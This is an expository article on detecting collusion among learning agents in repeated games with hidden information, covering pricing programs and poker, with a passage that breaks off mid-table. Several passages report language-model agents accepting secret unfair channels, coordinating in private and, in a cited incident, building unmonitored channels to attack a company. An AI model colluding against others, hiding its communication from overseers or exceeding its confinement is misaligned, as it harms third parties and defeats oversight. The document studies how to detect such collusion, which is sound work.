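# Detecting Collusion Among Learning Agents in Repeated Games with Hidden Information

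## Repeated games with hidden information, and what counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation between some of the participants in a market, a game or an organisation at the expense of the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) lists the usual commercial forms, in which firms conspire to fix prices, rig bids or divide a market among themselves. Learning agents, which are programs that adjust their behaviour according to the rewards it brings, can end up doing something similar. Pricing programs that compete in the same market every day may settle on high prices, and two poker programs may bet to drive a third out of the hand. Agents built on large language models may send each other messages that nobody else reads.

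In such cases, each act tends to be unremarkable on its own. A seller may charge what it likes and a poker player may raise on a bad hand, so an auditor (whoever runs a detection method) has to look for collusion in how several agents' acts fit together over many rounds. Most of the vocabulary comes from game theory. Much of the difficulty comes from the agents seeing only part of what the others do.

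### Stage games, repetition and returns

In a simple pricing game, two sellers offer the same product, which costs them nothing to supply. Each round, both charge either 2 or 3 without knowing the other's choice. A buyer buys one unit from the cheaper seller, and if the prices are equal, the sellers share the sale. If both charge 2, each makes a profit of 1, and if both charge 3, each makes 1.5. If one charges 2 and the other charges 3, the cheaper seller makes 2 and the other makes nothing.

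A single round like this is a *stage game*. A seller earns more by charging 2 whatever its rival does. If the rival charges 3, the seller earns 2 instead of 1.5, and if the rival charges 2, it earns 1 instead of 0. Both charging 2 is therefore the only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Both sellers would prefer that they both charge 3, but in a single round neither has a reason to keep its price there.

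Repetition can supply one. In a *repeated game*, the players play the same stage game again and again, and each can base its next action on what it has seen so far. To compare streams of profit, game theorists multiply each round's profit by a *discount factor* δ once for every earlier round. This factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the future counts. An agent's *return* is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. Suppose each seller charges 3 until it sees the other charge 2, and then charges 2 forever, a policy known as grim trigger. Staying at 3 earns 1.5 a round, which is worth 1.5/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting earns 2 once and then 1 a round, which is worth 2 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/2. *The Complexity of Verifying Finite State Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (Qiu, 2015) finds the same threshold in a standard prisoner's dilemma.

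The calculation assumes that each seller sees the other's price. Most of the settings in which people worry about learning agents are not like that, and they call for a more general model, the *partially observable stochastic game*. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by seven components:

- a set of agents;
- a set of states the world can be in;
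- a probability distribution over the initial state;
- the actions open to each agent;
- the observations each agent can receive;
- a rule that gives, for every state and every combination of actions, the probability of each next state and each combination of observations;
- a reward function for each agent.

A repeated game is the special case in which the state never changes. *Bridging the Gap between Partially Observable Stochastic Games and Sparse POMDP Methods* (2024) defines an agent's *policy* as a map from the agent's history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over its next actions. A *joint policy* lists one policy per agent, and it is a Nash equilibrium if each policy is a best response to the others.

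An *information set* is a group of situations that an agent cannot tell apart. A poker player who holds two kings is in the same information set whether the opponent holds aces or a weak hand. Bernstein and colleagues point out that good play is harder to compute when there are several agents. With one agent, a single probability distribution over states summarizes everything relevant that the agent knows, but with several agents, each may hold a different distribution.

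*Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (2019) argues that the classical game tree does not represent public information or what a player knows when it is not that player's turn. It proposes a model that splits each observation into a public part, which all players share, and a private part. In poker, as *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains, the private part is the player's own cards and the public part is the board cards and the bets. An auditor needs this split because two honest agents who react to the same public card will often act alike without any arrangement.

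### Hidden actions in the pricing example

Now suppose that neither seller can see the other's price. Each sees only its own sales, and in one round in ten no buyer comes. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Iwasaki, Joe and colleagues, 2012) motivates its model with a very similar example, in which two store managers each set a price and count their own customers.

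Game theorists call this *imperfect monitoring* because the agents see a noisy signal of their rivals' actions instead of the actions themselves. The signal may be public, so that everyone receives the same one, or private, as it is here. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that people in AI security use "monitoring" to mean an outsider watching the agents. Below, "monitoring" means the agents observing each other, and the outsider is called the auditor.

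A seller who charges 3 and makes half a sale knows that its rival charged 3 too. If it sells nothing, it can't tell whether the rival undercut it. Suppose both normally charge 3, the rival undercuts in 5% of rounds, and every undercut leaves the seller without sales. The seller also sells nothing in a tenth of the other 95% of rounds, so it has no sales in 5% + 9.5% = 14.5% of all rounds. After a round without sales, the chance that the rival undercut is therefore 0.05/0.145, or about 34%. If the seller retaliates after every such round, it will be wrong about two times in three.

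To calculate the cost of such mistakes under grim trigger, suppose both sellers switch to 2 forever after the first blank round, and δ is 0.9. A buyer comes in nine rounds out of ten, so each seller's expected profit per round is 1.35 when both charge 3 and 0.9 when both charge 2. With visible prices, the agreement would last indefinitely and be worth 0.45/(1 − 0.9) = 4.5 more to each seller than competition. With hidden prices, it survives each round with probability 0.9, and its worth falls to 0.45/(1 − 0.81), about 2.4. It breaks down after ten rounds on average, even though neither seller has undercut the other. The sellers also have to be more patient to sustain it, with δ at least 5/9 instead of 1/2.

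A more lenient seller could wait for two blank rounds in a row. This works well against a rival who has moved to 2 for good. If the seller gave that a 5% chance beforehand, two blanks raise it to 84% and three to 98%. But a rival who undercuts intermittently, even every other round, escapes notice until a round without buyers happens to fall in between. The seller could instead count blanks over a long stretch, but this is slow. Telling a rival who undercuts 5% of the time from one who never does means distinguishing a blank rate of 14.5% from one of 10%, which takes roughly 300 rounds if the seller accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss.

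To choose its price well, each seller also has to guess what its rival has seen and how the rival will interpret it. Iwasaki and colleagues say these inferences become very complicated very quickly, even when the strategies are simple. In their model, any combination of signals can follow any combination of actions, so no player is ever certain of anything, whereas in the pricing example half a sale at a price of 3 is proof. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2012), a two-page version of the same work, reports a search through all 5,832 rules of behaviour with at most three internal states for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player usually, though not always, sees the other's move correctly. Only eleven could form an equilibrium over a reasonably wide range of error rates. Only one of those, which resumes cooperation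 after two periods of mutual punishment, was more efficient than grim trigger. Cooperation under hidden actions is therefore possible, but few simple policies support it.

An auditor lacks different information from the agents, and may know more or less than they do. An auditor who has only one seller's sales book is left with the same 34%. An auditor who has both sellers' posted prices sees every undercut at once and knows more about the past than either seller, but cannot tell from the prices alone why a seller chose them. A price of 2 after a blank round may be retaliation, ordinary competition, or a learning program trying something out. And if the log shows 3-3 in a thousand consecutive rounds, the auditor still does not know what would have followed an undercut, because nobody carries out a threat while it works.

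### What authors require of collusion

In the pricing example, when a sale happens at 3 instead of 2, the buyer pays 1 more and the sellers share the gain. Nearly every definition of collusion in use starts from this pattern, in which the colluding parties benefit together and someone else is harmed. Authors disagree about what else to require.

Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, define colluders as players who purposely work together to the detriment of everyone else in the game. Their detection method, however, uses records of play, which do not show intentions. The poker programs they tested it on included "accidental colluders", which always play as though allied with the player on their left or right, and sometimes benefit a neighbour by coincidence. They concede that telling these programs from real colluders may take a human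 investigator.

According to Rose and colleagues, *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, starts from three customary ingredients of collusion (secret agreement, intention, and mutual benefit at others' expense) and keeps only the last. Foxabbott and colleagues drop secret agreement because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide what they do, and intention because they prefer not to assume that an artificial system intends anything. They then define collusion by comparing returns under two joint policies, where the colluders do better and the victims worse under one than under the other.

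Recent evidence on language models gives some support to leaving intention out of the definition of collusion. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models a secret advantage, such as a private message channel with one other player, and told them it was unfair to the rest. Ten models each accepted at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging the unfairness, which looks like intention, or as near to it as one can observe. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every such offer, but accepted the same channel in 58% and 100% of cases when the offer didn't mention unfairness. Because the wording changed their answers so much, whether a model accepts or refuses is a poor guide to any settled disposition.

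Rose and colleagues raise a different objection to Foxabbott's definition. It relies on returns, which presuppose that each agent has a known and coherent utility, and it is not clear that language models have one. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, confined to isolated test environments, built themselves unmonitored channels and coordinated an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. None of the agents lost by the attack, and none obviously gained. Adding Hugging Face to the list of players, like the buyer in the pricing example, would still leave the colluders' benefit undefined. The objection is strong for agents of this kind but has little force for pricing programs, whose profit anyone with the accounts can compute.

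Rose and colleagues let an outside party, such as the platform's operator, label actions as harmful or harmless instead of using returns, and they also require communication. They call it coordination rather than collusion when agents do harm together without communicating. This requirement is weaker than it sounds, because it counts indirect messages through intermediaries and even the observation of another agent's past actions, which is nearly always possible to some degree in a repeated game. A further clause makes the requirement stricter by specifying that the agent would not have taken the harmful action without the communication. Since an auditor can seldom rerun history to check this, Rose and colleagues settle in practice for a correlation between communication and harmful action.

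In research on pricing agents, an outcome can count as collusion without any communication. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the term for outcomes in which agents sustain payoffs above the Nash level while a third party's welfare falls below it. It argues that Q-learning agents (programs that learn a value for each action in each situation by trial and error) reach such outcomes through built-in retaliation, which brings a threat of punishment with it. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) found no evidence of credible threats among its pairs of pretrained pricing policies, and suggests that realistic collusion may not depend on them. The two findings concern different agents and need not conflict, but they count against making punishment part of the definition, because an auditor who required it would clear some pairs that charge customers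 just as much as pairs that punish.

Two other uses of the term "collusion" are quite different from the rest. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it whenever an agent fails to keep to its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents, whether or not anyone benefits. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of language-model agents, describes "collusion on paper", in which agents plan in their messages to collude but often do not carry out the plan. These agents are colluding under a definition based on messages, but mostly not under one based on returns.

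One case shows how far the definitions diverge. Suppose both sellers run programs that charge 3 in every round, regardless of past sales. Neither program sends messages, and neither would retaliate. Each was built only to earn money for its owner.

| Definition | Asks for, beyond harm to others | Two sellers who always charge 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mazrooei and colleagues | Joint benefit and intention | Not collusion, unless someone arranged it |
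| Foxabbott and colleagues | Joint benefit, measured in returns | Collusion, compared with both charging 2 |
| *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* | Payoffs above the Nash level | Collusion |
| Rose and colleagues | Communication that leads to the harmful action | Coordination, since nothing either seller observes affects its price |
| *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* | Departure from an assigned role (harm not required) | Not collusion |

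The verdict under Rose and colleagues' definition holds for the version with the causal clause. Under the correlational version the case is open, because each seller observes the other's past price through its own half-sales, and constant prices leave no correlation to examine. The buyer pays 3 either way, which is the best argument for treating joint benefit and harm as the core of the definition and the other ingredients as evidence of how the outcome came about. A court or platform that has to assign blame may reasonably require more than that.

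### Collusion and cheating

Mazrooei and colleagues also distinguish collusion from cheating, which they define as using actions or information that the rules of the game do not permit. Two poker players who tell each other their cards are cheating, because each then knows something outside its own information set. Colluders use only strategies that the rules allow. For example, a player might raise whenever its partner has raised, regardless of its own cards. This doubles the cost of staying in, so the other players fold more often and the pair wins more pots.

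The line between collusion and cheating is clear in principle but harder to apply to agents whose rules are set in software. In Zeng and Rudzicz's card game, Liar's Bar, four players lay cards face down and make claims about them that only the next player may challenge. A secret channel shows each of two allied players the other's latest message in addition to its normal view. The moves, the rewards and the other players' observations stay the same. Under the original rules this is cheating, because the partners can tell each other their hands. Zeng and Rudzicz call it collusion, in Foxabbott's sense. One could also argue that whoever runs the game provided the channel, so the rules now include it. The distinction matters less for detection than for blame, since a partner who stops challenging one particular player leaves the same record either way. Mazrooei and colleagues expected that their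 technique might also catch cheats, but they did not test this.

### What a detector takes in and what it gives back

Detection methods differ mainly in what the auditor needs access to. If the auditor has the agents' policies, it can run them against each other, or against substitutes, and compute returns directly. More often it has only logs, though these can contain more than any player saw. The poker records that Mazrooei and colleagues used include every action and every card dealt, even the private ones. An auditor who can experiment on a live system may make one agent depart from its usual action (a *forced deviation*) and watch how the others respond. In the pricing example, this would immediately show whether a threat sustains the price of 3. An auditor with access to the inside of a neural network can also read its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes between input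 and output, as Rose and colleagues do.

The two methods also produce different outputs. Mazrooei and colleagues' method gives every pair of agents a suspicion score and ranks the pairs. They say the ranking does not establish with statistical significance whether any given pair is colluding, and they liken it to screening, which helps human investigators decide where to look first. Rose and colleagues use a statistical test of the null hypothesis that no group of agents is colluding against the alternative that at least one group is. The test does not need to identify which group.

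Identifying which agents are colluding is a larger task than detecting whether any are, because n agents can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more. That is 11 groups for four agents and 1,013 for ten. The pricing example has only one possible group of sellers, so the auditor only needs to determine whether they collude.

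## Comparing returns with a reference joint policy

An auditor who has the agents' policies, or can run them in a simulator, can look for collusion by comparing each agent's return under the observed joint policy with its return under a *reference policy*, a joint policy that represents non-collusive behaviour. If some agents do better under the observed policy and others do worse, the auditor can treat the first group as possible colluders and the second as possible victims. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference policy.

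### Weak and strong collusion

Write Uᵢ(π) for agent i's return under the joint policy π, so that Uᵢ(π) = E[r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …], where rₜ is the agent's reward in round t. Foxabbott and colleagues build two definitions of collusion on this quantity, which Zeng and Rudzicz restate. Let π be the reference and π′ the observed joint policy. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π, for a set of colluders C against a set of victims V, if and only if:

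- C and V have no member in common, C has at least two members and V has at least one;
- Uᵢ(π′) > Uᵢ(π) for every agent i in C;
- Uⱼ(π′) < Uⱼ(π) for every agent j in V.

*Strong collusion* additionally requires π and π′ both to be Nash equilibria of the game.

In the pricing example, suppose the buyer counts as an agent and values the product at 4, prices are visible, and δ is 0.9. If both sellers always charge 2, each seller's return is 10 and the buyer's is 20. If both always charge 3, each seller's return is 15 and the buyer's is 10. Always charging 3 is therefore weakly collusive relative to always charging 2. It isn't strongly collusive, because a seller who undercut in every round would earn 20. Two sellers who follow grim trigger also charge 3 in every round and earn 15 each, but neither gains by deviating, so they are strongly collusive.

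The returns are the same in both cases, so an auditor cannot tell weak from strong collusion from returns alone. Checking for a Nash equilibrium takes much more computation, because it involves every policy an agent could switch to. Zeng and Rudzicz test only the weak definition for this reason, and because language models need not play equilibria. Testing the strong definition would still be useful, because when collusion meets it, no agent has a reason to abandon the arrangement on its own.

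### How the reference changes the verdict

Suppose three programs, A, B and C, bid for the same contracts and currently earn returns of 12, 12 and 6. The returns below are invented, and each row gives a reference that an auditor might plausibly use.

| Reference | A | B | C | Verdict on returns of 12, 12 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs trained separately | 10 | 10 | 10 | A and B collude against C |
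| The same programs a month earlier | 14 | 9 | 5 | B and C collude against A |
| A bidding war | 7 | 7 | 4 | No collusion, since all three gained |
| The policies with the highest total return | 13 | 13 | 13 | No collusion, since all three lost |

The programs behave identically in every row, but C is a victim in the first and a colluder in the second. The verdict also depends on who counts as an agent. If the auditor included the customer who pays for the contracts, the verdict in the bidding-war row would probably become collusion by all three programs against the customer.

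The strong definition requires the reference to be a Nash equilibrium, which rules out some of these rows but may leave several. In the pricing example, always charging 2 and grim trigger are both equilibria when δ is 0.9. If the auditor takes grim trigger as the reference, two sellers who charge 3 show no gain over the reference. Dutta, Levine and Modica (2018) model collusion as this kind of selection, in which a group agrees on whichever equilibrium among its members serves it best, given how everyone else plays. An auditor who computes a single equilibrium of a repeated game to use as the reference may therefore get the collusive one.

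Work on pricing commonly uses the equilibrium of the stage game instead, as though the sellers would meet only once. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) take this approach in *Learning to Charge More*, which presents a theory of how Q-learning sellers arrive at prices above the competitive level. Their games have both a one-stage Nash price and a price that makes collusion possible. The convention is sensible for pricing, where the one-stage outcome naturally represents competition. The meaning of that outcome is less obvious in a card game or for a team of agents that share an employer.

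### The collusion index

With a competitive reference and a fully collusive one, the auditor can also say how far the sellers have gone from one to the other. The *collusion index* is

(average profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit),

where monopoly profit is what each seller would earn on average if they set their prices as a single firm. The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at full collusion. In the pricing example with a buyer in every round, Nash profit is 1 and monopoly profit is 1.5, so two sellers who both charge 3 in half the rounds and 2 in the other half score 0.5.

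To compute the index, the auditor must know the sellers' costs and how sales would respond to every combination of prices, including combinations nobody has charged. A researcher who wrote the simulator knows all this, but an auditor of a real market has to estimate it. Small errors in the estimates can change the index a lot because its denominator is usually small. If the sellers' average profit is 1.25 and the auditor puts Nash profit at 1.2 instead of 1, the index falls from 0.5 to 0.17.

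The index for a given pair of policies also depends on the period measured and on whether profits are discounted. For example, the grim-trigger sellers who cannot see each other's prices fall back to a price of 2 after the first round without a buyer. Their expected index is 0.65 over the first ten rounds and 0.01 over a thousand. Discounting profits at 0.9 a round gives 0.53.

Because the index averages over sellers, it can also disagree with the weak definition. Suppose both sellers charge 3 in half the rounds, and in the other half the first charges 2 while the second stays at 3. The first earns 1.75 a round and the second 0.75. The index is 0.5, but only the first seller has gained relative to competition. The second is worse off, so the two are not colluding under the weak definition.

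### Estimating returns from simulated play

Zeng and Rudzicz note that computing returns exactly is intractable in general when agents have hidden information. In practice, the auditor plays the game many times under each joint policy and averages the results, which introduces sampling error. Sampling error is a serious problem for a definition that depends only on whether each return went up or down.

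Suppose that four agents' true returns are the same under both policies, so each estimated difference is noise, and that each difference is independent of the others and equally likely to be positive or negative. At least two agents will appear to gain and at least one to lose in 10 of the 16 possible patterns (62.5%). An auditor who picks the colluders and victims after looking at the returns will therefore usually find some. Naming two colluders and two victims beforehand makes the method much more reliable, because only one pattern in 16 fits. Requiring each difference to be clearly larger than its error also makes it much more reliable.

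### Regret against a cooperative optimum

When agents are supposed to work as a team, a natural reference is the best result the team could have achieved. *Colosseum* uses this reference in *distributed constraint optimisation problems*, where each agent controls some of the choices and a known formula gives the total value of all the choices together. In one of its environments, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims at most one task. The team's score rises with the number and priority of the tasks claimed, and falls with their cost and with duplicate claims. The agents talk for several rounds and then choose once, so this is a stage game preceded by conversation, with no later rounds in which agents could retaliate.

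Let F be the team's score, x\* the best set of choices, and x̃ the set that results when a coalition makes its own choices and everyone else keeps to a baseline. The coalition is *Δ-collusive* if F(x\*) − F(x̃) ≥ Δ, for some Δ > 0. In practice, x\* is what the system produces when it runs normally, since agents aren't guaranteed to find the optimum. Unlike weak collusion, this definition doesn't require the coalition to gain anything, and two incompetent agents could also satisfy it.

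*Colosseum* therefore adds a second measure. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. (Calibrated regret, covered in a later section, involves replacing choices consistently over a whole record of play.) *Coalition advantage* is the outsiders' average regret minus the coalition's average regret, so it is positive when the coalition has come closer than the outsiders to its best available result.

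The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without any suggestion that they should collude, and compared the outcome with runs in which all agents shared one public channel. It covered nineteen models with ten random seeds each. A language model, GPT-5.4, also read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. With the private channel, this rating rose by 0.51 on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may well be no effect. Advantage increased in eleven of the nineteen models, and if increases and decreases were equally likely, at least that many would increase about a third of the time.

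When *Colosseum* extended its test of one model, GPT-4.1-mini, to 50 seeds, the model's advantage increased by an average of 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). *Colosseum* chose this model because it scored high in the first round, so the result is suggestive at best. Such comparisons are also noisy. The reported effect size implies that differences between paired runs have a standard deviation of about 7.5, so with ten pairs the standard error would be about 2.4, which is larger than the average increase.

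Across models, the judge's ratings and coalition advantage showed no significant correlation. The two measures probably pick up different things. Judge error is a less likely explanation, because in a check on 36 transcripts the judge agreed with the consensus of human readers about as well as an individual human did. The "collusion on paper" described earlier is an example of how the measures can differ. When *Colosseum* told agents running on Kimi-K2-Instruct to collude, they did not take the better choices available to them, even when they were allowed to act first. A comparison of returns cannot detect an attempt like this, although the same agents might succeed next time.

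The hospital environment shows the opposite problem, in which collusion succeeds without measurable harm to the team. One agent controls the supplies that the departments share. Coalitions that included this agent and were told to favour themselves while preserving the overall result had low regret (0.02 to 0.08 on a normalised scale), and the whole system's regret stayed at the level of the honest runs. An auditor who tracked only the team's score would have missed the collusion. When coalitions were instead told to damage the team even if they harmed themselves, overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. That counts as Δ-collusion, but not as weak collusion if it left the members worse off.

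All of this assumes that the auditor already knows which agents form the coalition. *Colosseum* also acknowledges that the private channel gives the pair both secrecy and extra room to communicate, and that the experiment cannot fully separate their effects.

### Realised payoffs in two games

Zeng and Rudzicz apply the weak definition to agents that compete. Four small open-weight language models, one per player, played sequences of 50 games of Liar's Bar and 20 games of Cleanup, with three random seeds. In Cleanup, players collect apples on a grid, must clean a river to keep the apples growing, and can freeze a neighbour for five steps. Two players received a secret channel from game 20 of Liar's Bar or game 5 of Cleanup. The reference was a set of runs in which nobody was offered a tool. The mean scores per game were:

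| Pair of players | Before the channel | After the channel | No-tool runs, same later games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, partners | 10.33 | 31.80 | 8.65 |
| Liar's Bar, other players | 2.99 | 3.06 | 3.89 |
| Cleanup, partners | 6.79 | 5.87 | 5.96 |
| Cleanup, other players | 5.54 | 0.32 | 5.84 |

In Liar's Bar, the partners gained relative to the no-tool runs and the other players lost, so Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that both conditions hold. The partners' gain is large under any reference, but the evidence that the others lost is much weaker. The other players did no worse than in their own earlier games. Before anyone had a channel, they already trailed the no-tool runs by 2.99 to 3.90, a slightly wider gap than the later one, so the channel can hardly have caused the difference.

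Cleanup has the reverse pattern. The other players' scores collapsed, but the partners did no better than before or than in the no-tool runs. Zeng and Rudzicz acknowledge that the harm came mainly from suppressing the victims, but argue that the partners' cumulative scores still rose above the reference. But combining the means in the table with the no-tool mean of 6.33 for the first four games implies a total of about 121 points per partner in both cases. On these figures, the secret channel in Cleanup does not meet the weak definition, even though it did more damage than anything in Liar's Bar.

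In Cleanup, the evidence for collusion is somewhat stronger with a second tool, a secret hint on how to play. After the hint arrived, the partners averaged 6.61, against 5.62 in the no-tool runs, while the other players' average fell from 6.19 to 0.06. But the partners who received the hint had already been ahead before it arrived, by 6.35 to 5.83. The means also combine both partners, whereas the definition requires each of them to gain. Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory because games within a run share a history.

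### Skill or collusion

Even the partners' large gain in Liar's Bar may not be entirely due to collusion. They challenged 97.6% of the claims they could before they had the channel, and 30.7% afterwards. The game gives 2 points for challenging a bluff, 2 for letting an honest play pass, and −1 for challenging an honest play and surviving the penalty. On these points alone, letting a claim pass scores higher on average whenever the previous player bluffs less than 60% of the time. The partners bluffed about half the time, so a player who challenged them less often would have earned more of these points even without an alliance. The messages show that the partners agreed not to challenge each other, but the scores don't show how much of the gain came from those agreements.

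If two poker players take lessons separately and both improve, they win more and the third player loses more, which is weak collusion relative to last month's play. An auditor who can run the policies can check whether a gain depends on the agents' policies being used together by changing one agent at a time. In the example of programs A, B and C, the reference is the separately trained programs. If A's current policy earns A 12 when B and C keep their reference policies, and B's current policy earns B 12 when A and C keep theirs, then each has found a better policy on its own, and that is enough to explain the joint result of 12, 12 and 6. If either policy alone earns its owner only 9, but both owners earn 12 when the policies are used together, then the gain depends on the combination.

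The pricing example follows the second pattern, since a seller who raises its price alone loses its sales, and both sellers gain only if they raise prices together. Honest teamwork can produce the same pattern, so the test narrows the possibilities but cannot prove collusion. The auditor must also be able to run the agents' policies in new combinations. A log of past play contains only the combination that occurred, so an auditor with only a log must estimate from it how each agent's actions affected the others' returns.

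## Attributing gains and losses to each agent's actions

An auditor with only a log can estimate how each action changed every agent's expected payoff. Mazrooei and colleagues built their poker collusion detector this way. They collect the estimates in a *collusion table*, a matrix whose entries show how much each agent's actions changed each agent's expected payoff.

They adapted the idea from research on measuring poker skill, where luck can hide large differences between players for a long time. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes an 80,000-hand match that a program lost to four professionals. Professionals consider the margin huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

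### Valuing each action

The method needs a *value function* for each seat, which estimates how much the player in that seat will win or lose in a hand, given everything that has happened so far, including the private cards. Each seat needs its own function because some positions are more profitable than others. In *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, a master's thesis on the same method, Mazrooei (2012) had three programs that were not colluding play a million hands without changing seats. The last to act won 276 milli-big-blinds (mbb) per hand, and the other two lost 95 and 182. A milli-big-blind is a thousandth of the big blind, a forced bet at the start of each hand.

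Suppose P and Q are secretly partners against R. P has a decent hand and Q has a poor one. The table shows made-up values, in chips, for each player after each event.

| Event | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deal | +3 | −5 | +2 |
| P raises | +4 | −5 | +1 |
| Q raises | +12 | −7 | −5 |
| R folds, then P raises again | +12 | −7 | −5 |
| Q folds and P takes the pot | +15 | −10 | −5 |

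Q's raise increased P's value by 8 and Q's fold increased it by another 3, so Q's effect on P is +11. Q's effect is −5 on itself and −6 on R. P's own raises added 1 to P's value, and R's fold changed nothing because the value function's estimates already accounted for it. The deal added 3 to P's value, so P's total gain is 11 + 1 + 3 = 15, which equals the number of chips P won.

In general, the effect of agent k on agent j in one hand is

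C(j, k) = Σ [Vⱼ(ha) − Vⱼ(h)],

where the sum runs over every point h at which k acted, a is the action k took there, ha is the hand up to and including that action, and Vⱼ is the value function for j's seat. To summarise many hands between the same agents, the auditor averages each entry over the hands. At the end of a hand, the value function must equal the actual payoff. An agent's payoff is therefore its seat's starting value plus the effects of all the agents and of chance. Poker is also a zero-sum game, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one agent's effects on everybody, itself included, must add up to zero too.

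### Two scores for a pair

Mazrooei and colleagues illustrate the table with a hand between agents A, B and C. Each entry shows how the actions of the agent in that column affected the agent in that row.

| Effect on | By A | By B | By C | By chance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

The published version gives C's effect on A as +2, which must be a misprint for +1. Only +1 makes C's column add up to zero and agrees with the published scores for A and C.

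The *total impact score* of a pair adds up the four effects that the two agents have on themselves and each other:

T(j, k) = C(j, j) + C(j, k) + C(k, j) + C(k, k).

For A and B, this is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12. The *marginal impact score* measures whether each agent treats its partner better than it treats everyone else:

M(j, k) = [C(k, j) − average of C(i, j)] + [C(j, k) − average of C(i, k)],

where both averages run over all agents i outside the pair. A helped B by 8 and cost C 5, a difference of 13. B helped A by 13 and cost C 7, a difference of 20. The marginal impact score of A and B is therefore +33. The other two pairs have negative scores: −10 and −14 for A and C, and −14 and −19 for B and C.

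In a three-player zero-sum game, a pair's total impact simplifies to the amount the third player loses from the pair's actions, here 5 + 7 = 12. The pair's marginal impact is its total impact plus the help the partners gave each other, here 12 + 8 + 13 = 33. The marginal score therefore gives extra weight to help between two agents, even if only one of them helps the other.

The example also shows why chance needs its own column. A and B both lost money on this hand and C won 30, so an auditor who looked only at winnings would have no reason to suspect A and B. But C gained 45 from the cards, lost 12 through A's and B's actions, and lost 3 through its own. Mazrooei leaves luck and seating out of the scores because colluders can affect the game only through their actions. Luck averages out at zero only if the value before a card appears equals the average of the values after each card that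 could appear. When it does, leaving luck out removes noise without favouring any player.

### Training programs to collude

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no records of human play in which the colluders were identified, so they trained programs to collude. They used *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), in which strategies improve by playing against each other many times. At every information set, the algorithm keeps a running total for each action of how much better that action would have done than the current strategy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes this total, for action a at information set I after T rounds of training, as

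Rᵀ(I, a) = Σ [vᵗ(I, a) − vᵗ(I)],

where the sum runs over rounds t. Here vᵗ(I, a) is the value of taking a and vᵗ(I) is the value of following the current strategy, both weighted by the probability that the other players' choices lead to I. The algorithm then chooses actions with larger positive totals more often. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. With three players there is no such guarantee, but CFR strategies tend to play well in practice.

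To produce colluders, Mazrooei and colleagues changed what the programs were trying to maximise. A colluder i with partner j received its own payoff plus a share λ of its partner's:

ûᵢ = uᵢ + λuⱼ.

They chose λ = 0.9, the most profitable of the values they tried. If λ were 1, a colluder would not care which partner won once everyone else had folded, and would then play at random. The paper reports that the pair's advantage over an honest opponent was 53.08 mbb per hand. Mazrooei's thesis gives 58.69 for λ = 0.9 and 53.08 for λ = 0.99, and its seat-by-seat results support the higher figure for 0.9.

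In those results, colluders in the first and last seats jointly won 101 mbb per hand more than they did with honest play. The player in the first seat lost 299 instead of 95, while its partner won 582 instead of 276. With fixed seats, this would not even be weak collusion, because one partner was worse off. Both gained only because they took turns in the last seat.

### Fourteen agents, 91 pairs

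The game was three-player limit [2-4] Hold'em, a shortened form of Texas Hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and three public cards appear between two rounds of betting, each with at most four raises. Mazrooei and colleagues created seven types of agent:

- two colluders, who collude only when both are at the table;
- an honest player;
- a defender, who plays a strategy trained against colluders whenever the colluders are both present;
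- a paranoid player, who always plays that strategy;
- two accidental colluders, one favouring the player on its left and one the player on its right.

Each type came in a strong and a weak version. The strong agents could tell every starting hand apart and sorted situations after the public cards into 3,700 groups. The weak agents used 5 groups before the public cards and 25 afterwards. Every possible trio played a million hands, for a total of 364 million. Each of the 91 pairs played in 12 trios, and Mazrooei and colleagues averaged the pair's scores over those trios.

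They computed the scores with two value functions, each of which estimates how a hand would end if everyone played a particular honest strategy from a given point on. The first used the strategy of the strong honest agent, and the second used one of intermediate strength that no agent in the population played. In both, the players always took the strategy's most probable action. The table shows where the two colluding pairs ranked among the 91 pairs, with their scores in mbb per hand.

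| Value function | Hands per trio | Score | Strong colluders | Weak colluders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000,000 | Total impact | 1st (100.6) | 2nd (38.6) |
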